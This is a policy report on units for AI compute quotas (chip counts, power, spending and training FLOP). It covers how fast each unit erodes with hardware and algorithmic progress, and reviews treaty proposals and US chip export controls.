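# Units for compute quotas: chips, power, spending and training FLOP, and how often each needs revision

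## What a compute quota limits and how its unit relates to capability

A compute quota caps the computing resources that a state or firm may hold or use for artificial intelligence (AI), in order to limit how capable the resulting systems can be. Drafters can set the cap in one of four main units: the number of specialised chips, the electrical power that feeds those chips, the money a developer spends on computing, or the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a system. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so the same number of chips, watts, dollars or operations yields a more capable system later than it does today. The speed of this change differs between units, so the choice of unit affects how often the quota would need revision.

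### Training runs, chips and operations

Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of data through a network and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numerical values, to improve its output. The whole process is called a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge and has traditionally taken most of the computing, from later steps that use less, such as fine-tuning on narrower data. Inference is the computing that a finished model needs to answer its users.

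Definitions of total training compute vary. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers any process that optimises a model's parameters.

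AI models are trained on AI chips, which perform many multiplications in parallel. Their speed is usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic steps in a whole training run, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to how fast it goes. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

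A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. US export rules adjust for this with Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit width. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or 15,824, and its 8-bit speed gives nearly the same result.

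### Why proposals cap an input

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they write that nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new system will be able to do. A test after training comes late for a rule meant to keep the system from existing, since by then someone can copy, steal or release it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failure modes nobody has yet thought of. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally let an international body approve a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) for each system. They judge the science too immature for this and use a limit on pre-training computation as a stand-in.

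Training computation has practical advantages as a proxy for capability. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, notes that a developer can calculate how many operations a planned training run will take from the model's design and the amount of data, and that a cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model. Training computation is also hard to game, because cutting it to stay under a limit normally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can deliberately lower a benchmark score without reducing the model's underlying ability. The link between computation and performance rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that more training computation has predictably improved performance across many kinds of model.

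### Ceilings that forbid and thresholds that trigger duties

Many of the computing limits in public debate are thresholds that trigger obligations, not quotas that cap computing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties but may continue. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim defends using such thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

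A quota forbids whatever exceeds it, while a threshold can instead trigger an assessment that sorts harmless systems from dangerous ones. Errors in the number are therefore more serious for a quota, because no second assessment follows. Scher and colleagues use both. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The ban would start slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025.

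*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Three have already been introduced, and two more are Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The other three, by Akash Wasil, Ben Harack and Mauricio Baker with their respective colleagues, focus on verification, as does the proposal by Scher and Thiergart. None of these four specifies a limit.

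| Proposal | Banned above (training FLOP) | Banned above (speed) | Licensed or monitored above (training FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of existing models) | none | 10²² | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
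| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Wasil, Harack, Baker (each with colleagues); Scher and Thiergart | none | none | none | none |

The thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is debatable because they mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a common threshold in regulatory proposals that triggers higher scrutiny, although the plan as a whole is meant to stop runs above its limit. The limits on computing speed amount to chip quotas, since at the H100's 16-bit speed, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100 chips and 10²⁰ FLOP/s to about 100,000. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to running AI systems, and the 10²⁷ FLOP cap applies to training them.

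No entry in the table sets a limit in watts or dollars. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss power as a way to find hidden facilities, since 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did include a dollar threshold. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train.

A ceiling on training FLOP, as these proposals define it, applies to each run separately, so a firm with many chips could carry out many runs just below the ceiling or serve millions of users. A ceiling on chips or power, however, applies to everything the holder does with them.

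### From the unit to effective compute

To compare quotas in different units, one needs a common scale at the far end. The usual choice is effective compute, which counts the operations of a training run and gives credit for better methods:

E = F × A

Here F is the training FLOP and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference date, when A equals 1. If researchers can later reach the same result with a quarter of the operations, A is 4, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴.

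*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same chain more generally, starting from money. One function turns dollars into operations and a second turns operations into performance, and both improve with time. Writing the second function as a single multiplier A is a simplification, because it assumes a better algorithm helps small and large runs in the same proportion.

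What remains is to express F in each unit. For chips:

F = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × run length

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip delivers over the run. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they spend time waiting for data. In an example from Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which adds up to 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double. The treaty lets clusters of up to sixteen chips go unmonitored partly because an owner could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

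For electrical power the chain is similar:

F = watts reaching the chips × speed per watt × utilization × run length

Only some of a data centre's electricity reaches the chips, because cooling and other overheads use the rest. If the quota limits electricity measured at the meter, an operator who cools more efficiently gets more computing from the same allowance. Speed per watt is the chip's energy efficiency.

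For money:

F = spending × FLOP bought per dollar

The second factor combines the hardware's price, speed and utilization. Heim assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 in 2024, which at half the 16-bit peak speed gives almost exactly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At that price a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so the two tests in the Californian bill were nearly equivalent when legislators wrote it. The tests diverge as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million then buys more than 10²⁶ operations.

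### The erosion rate of each unit

The erosion rate is the factor by which the effective compute obtainable under an unchanged quota grows each year. To derive it from the chains above, we divide next year's effective compute by this year's. Here g(x) is the yearly growth factor of x, so g = 1.5 means growth of 50 percent a year. Under a chip quota, the number of chips stays the same and cancels, leaving the growth factors of the other terms. The same method works for the other units.

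| Quota unit | Left free to grow | Erosion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | speed per chip, utilization, run length, algorithms | g(speed per chip) × g(utilization) × g(run length) × g(A) |
| Power at the chips | speed per watt, utilization, run length, algorithms | g(speed per watt) × g(utilization) × g(run length) × g(A) |
| Money | FLOP per dollar, algorithms | g(FLOP per dollar) × g(A) |
| Training FLOP | algorithms | g(A) |

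Two of these factors, utilization and run length, cannot grow for long. Utilization is capped at 100 percent, so a developer who raises it from 40 to 80 percent doubles the training FLOP but has little left to gain. Run length has no fixed limit, but a run that takes many years is of little use to a developer with competitors. Both factors still matter in a quota's first years, because a firm with a fixed stock of chips has a strong incentive to raise utilization and train for longer. A drafter who ignores this will underestimate what the quota permits in that period. Once those gains are used up, a chip quota erodes at g(speed per chip) × g(A) and a power quota at g(speed per watt) × g(A).

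Algorithmic progress appears in every row, so a quota in any unit erodes at a rate of at least g(A). As long as hardware improves at all, a quota in training FLOP erodes more slowly than one in any of the other three units.

A quota of 1,000 physical chips doesn't limit how fast each chip is. If the quota is instead 1,000 H100-equivalents, or is written in FLOP/s, it caps total speed, and effective compute can then rise only through higher utilization, longer runs or better algorithms. But Aguirre observes that as hardware gets faster, a fixed limit on speed restricts smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips.

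Faster hardware makes operations cheaper and a FLOP threshold harder to enforce, but it does not change how capable a model trained with a given number of FLOP will be. The literature does not always separate these two issues. The AI Act lists increased hardware efficiency among the reasons for changing its FLOP threshold. Heim calls this somewhat misplaced, because a faster chip makes 10²⁵ operations cheaper without making them produce a better model. The formula supports Heim. Koopmanschap and Barten correctly separate algorithmic progress, which lowers the threshold that an agreement needs, from hardware progress, which makes any given threshold harder to enforce because the same computation fits into a smaller building.

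### An example with invented numbers

In this example, four firms each have a quota in a different unit. At the start, A is 1 and all four quotas permit the same training run, which uses 1,000 chips at 50 percent utilization for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Each chip has a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts, so the FLOP quota is 5 × 10²⁴ and the power quota is 1 megawatt. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the spending quota is $5 million.

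Suppose that each year speed per chip grows by a factor of 1.5, speed per watt by 1.2, FLOP per dollar by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 2, while utilization and run length stay the same. These factors are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Unchanged quota | Erosion rate | Training FLOP after three years | Effective compute after three years | Growth since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
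| 1,000 chips | 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 27-fold |
| $5 million | 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 22-fold |
| 1 megawatt | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 14-fold |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8-fold |

The order of the first three rows depends entirely on the invented hardware rates, and measured rates could change it. The last row would stay last as long as hardware improves. Modest differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. The chip quota erodes only one and a half times as fast as the FLOP quota over one year, but after three years it permits more than three times as much effective compute as the FLOP quota does.

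The tolerance factor is the amount of this drift considered acceptable, which is a political decision. A factor of 10 would mean that effective compute under the quota may grow tenfold before the quota has to be tightened. The revision interval is the time effective compute takes to grow by that factor under an unchanged quota.

### More actors reach a capability, and the largest go further

The 27-fold growth in the first row also means that after three years, a developer needs only about 37 chips to match what took 1,000 at the start. Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the fall in the investment that a given level of performance requires, which lets more actors reach that level. They use "performance effect" for the rise in what a given investment achieves. They adapted both terms from Tucker and colleagues (2020), *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*,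 where the scarce input was data.

They illustrate the two effects with three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual or small academic group. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X. As an example of how far the access effect can go in a few years, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

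The performance effect erodes a quota, as described above, because a firm at the ceiling builds stronger systems every year. The access effect means that more developers need monitoring under the agreement. To keep Capability X out of reach altogether, a government has to lower the ceiling and apply it to developers who were once too small to matter.

The model of Pilz and colleagues first assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, then relaxes this assumption because the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else and so widened their lead. A binding quota would make the assumption more accurate for the largest developers by cutting back their growth in computing, while smaller firms could keep growing until they reached the same limit. One would expect developers to cluster just below that limit. How tightly they cluster depends on algorithms, because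 algorithmic efficiency, A, differs between companies. Frontier companies have largely stopped publishing their methods, and a company with better private algorithms gets more effective compute than its rivals from the same quota. A regulator who knows only the public methods would underestimate that company's effective compute.

Someone can also gain access to a capability without using any of a training quota, by downloading a released model or paying to use one over the internet.

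### What effective compute leaves out

Effective compute is only a proxy for capability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, measured by a metric such as a language model's error in predicting the next word, from capability, meaning the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance improves smoothly with computation, but capabilities can appear abruptly, so a tenfold rise in effective compute may add few new capabilities or many. The relation also varies by field. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, and Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models of this kind could help in developing weapons.

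Measuring A is also difficult. Heim notes that the result depends on the chosen performance metric, that little research exists, and that outsiders may need proprietary information and can measure A only after the model is trained. Having to wait until then removes the main advantage of capping an input. Heim therefore recommends that regulators set thresholds in plain training compute and review them regularly, and leaves effective compute to companies for internal use. Effective compute is more useful for measuring how fast a quota erodes than as the quota's unit.

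Developers can also raise a model's capability after pre-training. Heim estimated in April 2024 that techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting give a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. That was before OpenAI's o-series models, which Scher and colleagues cite as the start of a period in which developers also raise capability by using more compute for inference. A quota on training FLOP does not limit inference, while a quota on chips or power limits it to some extent because inference uses the same hardware as training.

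A quota also doesn't have to aim for a constant level of capability. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and the relationship between capability and risk can change too. Heim argues that if society becomes better at coping with models of a given strength, a threshold could stay where it is or even rise. Heim therefore treats the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a FLOP threshold would need to fall. The rate is an upper limit only if it includes gains made after pre-training, which many estimates of training compute leave out.

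## Quotas counted in chips

A quota on the number of chips is simple to state, and inspectors can check it by counting. But two stocks of 1,000 chips can differ greatly in speed, memory, how fast the chips exchange data and how well software uses them. Speed is the best documented of these differences.

### Growth in speed per chip

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year in leading machines that can support large training runs, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.7. Speed here means advertised peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The estimate is based on 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran. They were drawn from about 500 systems found in company announcements, the Top500 ranking and other public sources. All of these started up between 2019 and early 2025 and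 had at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system at the time.

Chips in general have improved more slowly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a dataset of more than 180 AI chips, with speeds taken from manufacturers' datasheets. It covers chips used to train notable models and others clearly built for machine learning. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues cite estimates, based on Epoch's hardware data, that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.38 a year for 16-bit numbers and 1.28 for 32-bit numbers. They think chips in the largest systems improved faster because those systems use the leading chips of their day, not average ones.

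For a chip quota, 1.6 is the better starting point, since a firm with a limited number of chips would buy the fastest available. But the dataset behind this estimate covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and three Nvidia generations (the V100, A100 and H100) dominate it, so the rate depends heavily on a few product launches. The rate also comes from a market with no cap on the number of chips. Under a cap, customers would pay more for very large chips, and manufacturers could respond by building them.

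More recent chips fit the range. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, which the company introduced in January 2026, list about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, roughly four times the speed of the H100, which reached customers in late 2022. That is growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A count of chips can mislead within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined speed doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster than in the previous quarter.

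### The part that comes from shorter numbers

Some of the gain in useful speed comes from number formats with fewer bits. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the speed of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits, and 3.0-fold when they used each system's fastest format out of 32, 16 and 8 bits. The ratio suggests that shorter formats contributed a factor of about 1.1 a year. Multiplying this by the 1.6 above gives roughly 1.8 a year for speed per chip, though the two factors come from slightly different sets of systems.

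Nvidia's specifications show a larger effect in the latest generation. The table gives peak speeds in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and uses a four-year gap between the two chips.

| Format | H100 | Rubin | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| Fastest format listed for training | 1.98 (8-bit) | 35 (4-bit) | 2.1 |

Halving the number of bits normally doubles a chip's speed. Rubin gains more than that between 16 and 8 bits because its designers prioritized the shorter formats. A developer gets the full benefit only if the model still trains well with such low-precision numbers, and the gains will run out because only two more halvings are possible after 4 bits. For the next few years, however, a drafter who uses only the 16-bit trend will probably underestimate how fast a chip quota erodes.

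### What counts as one chip

Manufacturers print many processors on a silicon wafer, cut it into pieces called dies, and mount the dies in packages that plug into a circuit board. The H100 has one main processor die per package, so "one chip" has an obvious meaning, but a Rubin package has two. 16-bit speed per die has therefore only about doubled since the H100, growing by a factor of 1.2 a year, and the rest of the gain comes from putting two dies in a package.

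Nvidia has counted its chips both by die and by package. In March 2025 it announced that it would count dies, and it named a planned rack of 72 Rubin packages NVL144. By January 2026 it had returned to counting packages and called the same rack NVL72. Under a quota of 144 chips, a firm could own one such rack if the quota counted dies, or two if it counted packages.

Cerebras, a US company, makes a single processor from each wafer instead of cutting it into many dies. Its WSE-3 covers about 46,000 square millimetres, while an H100 die covers roughly 800. Each would count as one unit under a quota that doesn't define "chip". Counting packages encourages manufacturers to put more dies in each package, and counting dies encourages them to make larger dies, with the wafer-sized processor as the extreme case. Drafters could count silicon area instead, but chips also get faster per square millimetre.

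### Replacing old chips

Once a firm reaches a cap on the number of chips it may hold, its computing capacity rises only when it replaces old chips with faster ones, not as soon as faster chips go on sale. Suppose a firm has filled its quota with brand-new chips, the best available chip becomes 1.6 times faster each year, and the firm replaces a fixed share of its stock annually, oldest first. Its total speed, as a multiple of the starting value, then grows as follows.

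| Share replaced each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 percent | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| All | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.5 |

If a fifth of the chips are replaced each year, total speed grows by only 12 percent in the first year. In the fifth year and each year after, it grows by 60 percent, the same rate as the speed of the best new chip. Slow replacement delays the erosion of a chip quota but doesn't reduce its eventual rate, so the first two years would be a poor guide to how often the quota needs revision.

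A binding cap would probably also lead firms to replace chips sooner. Without a cap, a firm can keep an old chip running for as long as it earns more than it costs to operate, but under a cap that chip uses up quota that could go to a faster one. The firm may then sell its working chips to buyers with room under their own quotas, which spreads capacity to more holders.

Limits on production change the result. If factories may make only enough chips to replace a tenth of the stock each year, the 10 percent row applies even if owners want to upgrade faster. If they may make only existing designs, replacements keep the stock in working order but do not make it faster. If production stops, the stock shrinks slowly as chips fail. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) note in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that chips last for several years and that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained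 its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the US tightened its rules in 2023.

### How long a capped cluster can train

A limit on chips, or on their combined speed, does not restrict how long the owner may run them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues cite an estimate that the ten largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year between 2019 and 2025. Recent large runs have often taken around 90 days. At that rate, runs would last a year after about four more years. Until then, longer runs would multiply the effective compute a chip quota allows for a single run by 1.4 each year, on top of gains from hardware and algorithms.

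The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies on long running times when it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. The two years it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, and other assumptions change the result:

days = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × speed per chip × utilization × 86,400)

| Number format on 16 H100s | Utilization | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
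|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50 percent | 730 |
| 8-bit | 40 percent | 910 |
| 16-bit | 50 percent | 1,460 |
| 16-bit | 40 percent | 1,830 |

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues use 40 percent as a typical utilization for large runs, so 730 days is close to the fast end of the range for H100s. Newer chips with the same H100-equivalent count could be much faster, because Scher and colleagues define the unit by 16-bit speed. Four Rubin packages count as about 16 H100-equivalents, but with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 330 days.

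Would anyone want to train for so long? In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI argued that very long runs are wasteful, because a developer who waits can start with better hardware and still finish by the same date. In their basic model, a developer with a fixed budget must finish by time T and chooses a starting time S. The computing that the budget buys grows exponentially at rate g, so the run achieves:

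F = (T − S) × H₀ × e^(gS)

where H₀ is the computing speed that the budget would buy at time zero. An earlier start gives more time, and a later start gives better hardware. F is largest when the run lasts exactly 1/g. With g = 0.281 a year for hardware, the limit is about 43 months. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and with all three included the limit fell to 5.4 months.

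A quota that caps total speed removes some of those reasons, because neither a bigger budget nor faster chips can add capacity. Better algorithms are the only reason left to wait. If algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, as in the invented example earlier, g is 0.69 and the best run length is about 17 months. A two-year run achieves 94 percent of the best possible effective compute, a four-year run 47 percent and a five-year run 29 percent. On these assumptions, the 730-day run is a reasonable plan for the owner of 16 H100s, but the 1,830-day run is not.

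The treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better algorithms. To the extent that this works, g falls and long runs on small clusters become more worthwhile, so in this respect the restriction weakens the treaty's limit on chips.

Epoch's model poorly describes how developers have behaved so far. Across 95 recorded runs, the chips were on average two and a half years old, which would be surprising if developers timed their runs to catch the newest hardware. The longest of those runs took six months, slightly more than the strictest version of the model allows. Developers seem mainly to weigh further improvement against the disadvantage of releasing late. An Epoch researcher has since said that about a year remains a plausible upper limit on run length while hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Someone training in secret on an unmonitored cluster has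 no release date to meet, so this limit is weaker for them.

### Counting performance instead of chips

Drafters can avoid most of these problems by capping the chips' combined speed, measured in H100-equivalents or Total Processing Performance (TPP). The number of dies in a package then doesn't matter. A faster chip uses up more of the quota than the one it replaces, so replacing old chips with faster ones no longer weakens the quota.

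Number formats still complicate the count. The H100's TPP is nearly the same at 16 and 8 bits, but Rubin's is about 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits. A Rubin package therefore counts as nearly nine H100s under US rules, which use the highest value, but as four when 16-bit speeds are compared.

There is no agreed number format for calculating H100-equivalents. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues take each system's speed in the shortest format it supports, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. This gives 110,000 H100-equivalents for the Chinese systems in their dataset and 850,000 for the American ones. Using 16-bit speeds for both the systems and the H100 changes the totals to about 190,000 and 920,000, and cuts the American lead from nearly eightfold to less than fivefold. Two governments negotiating equal or proportional quotas would therefore have good reason to argue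 over the definition.

Both units also leave out memory. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of reading often matters more than the speed of arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the two have the same TPP. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A quota in TPP would not have reflected this change, though the figure covers a single year of inference and doesn't carry over directly to training.

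Chip quotas also don't account for software, so a firm that improves the programs distributing work across its chips can raise its utilization without using more of its quota.

### Chips redesigned to fit export limits

Manufacturers can respond to a performance limit by selling chips that avoid it, as Nvidia did under US export controls on AI chips. The first version of the controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit on the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China. These matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links, so the rule did not cover them.

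A year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It removed the test for data exchange and restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also restricted chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by die area) was high, so that buyers could not reach the same total with a larger number of small chips. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping some chips just below the limits, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

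Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400, roughly 15 percent of the H100's. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it well suited to inference. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, according to the law firm Steptoe. The government later approved sales.

The government took about 12 months to respond to the A800 and about 18 months to respond to the H20. Nvidia had designed each product around the quantities that the rule measured, so neither delay had much to do with general progress in hardware. A quota in TPP would give every manufacturer the same incentive to design around the measure. Drafters should therefore expect to revise the definition more often than hardware growth alone requires.

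### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, is the closest the US has come to a national chip quota. It largely exempted 18 close allies and kept the existing strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It set limits in total processing performance (TPP) for companies in every other country.

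The default limit was 790 million TPP per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The cap applied to installed stock, so chips that had failed, or that the owner had lost, resold or moved elsewhere, no longer counted. Because the unit was TPP, newer hardware would not have loosened the cap. The limit corresponds to only about 5,600 Rubin packages, so a cap of 50,000 physical chips would have allowed almost nine times as much TPP once buyers switched to Rubin.

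A country's total could still exceed the default allocation. The bureau could double the allocation if the country's government gave security assurances. Individual customers could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and Steptoe notes that these imports did not count towards the country's cap. Companies that passed a security review had a separate allocation, which rose on a fixed schedule, in each country where they operated.

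| Period | Cumulative limit per company and country (million TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The limit rose eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in the speed of the leading AI supercomputers. The bureau had estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the limit about 12 months behind that estimate. It wanted to keep these companies a fixed distance behind the frontier, which requires a rising cap, whereas a quota meant to hold capability constant would have to fall over time.

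The bureau declined to set allocations beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry, and planned to review them every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It was unwilling to forecast more than three years ahead, even with a unit that adjusts for faster chips.

The quotas were never tested in practice. In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework and would replace it. Most of its provisions remained in the regulations until the bureau formally rescinded them on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

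### A cap tied to US sales

In January 2026 the US adopted a different kind of volume limit for sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips there. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the US when the rule appeared. An independent laboratory must test samples before export.

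For each product, the TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP shipped to customers in the US since the product's launch. The cap applies to cumulative sales, so retiring an old chip in China does not allow another to be exported. The cap cannot fall, because cumulative US sales never decrease, but it levels off when American buyers move to newer chips.

Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the rule could allow as many as 2 million H200s. Measured in TPP, that is about 40 times the Diffusion Framework's default allocation for a country. They estimate that the US has between 9 and 12 times as much AI computing capacity as China, and they propose a cap that would keep the overall ratio at about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, has suggested stopping sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

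A ratio does not need revision when chips improve, because both sides are measured in the same way. But it limits only the gap between two countries. If US capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, the Chinese capacity that the ratio permits also grows 2.5-fold. If the quota is meant to restrict how capable AI systems become, that growth would weaken it faster than hardware improvements alone would weaken a fixed limit on the number of chips.

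Regulators would also have to know China's capacity, which depends on legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and how long chips last. Estimates differ widely. For 2025, US officials put Huawei's output of AI chips at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn against calculating the ratio only once a year, because one wrong estimate would then affect a full year of orders, and the chips would stay in use long after the correction.

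The volume limit does not currently restrain H200 sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Framework also extended US controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 chips at the H100's rating, or about 86 packages at Rubin's, which is little more than a single rack. Morrison Foerster points out that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot split a large cluster across several sites to stay below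 the threshold. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

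## Quotas counted in electrical power

AI chips are small enough to smuggle, but running large numbers of them takes a great deal of electricity. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compare to the use of 250,000 US households. A quota in megawatts limits any hardware that draws power through the meter, so inspectors don't have to count chips or agree on a definition of one.

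### Finding large sites

Outsiders can locate most big AI data centres from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that distinguish them from warehouses in satellite images: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. US operators normally need air-quality permits for the generators, and the applications often list the generators' number and size. Epoch estimates how much power the computing equipment uses from the number and size of the cooling units, and about 80 percent of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

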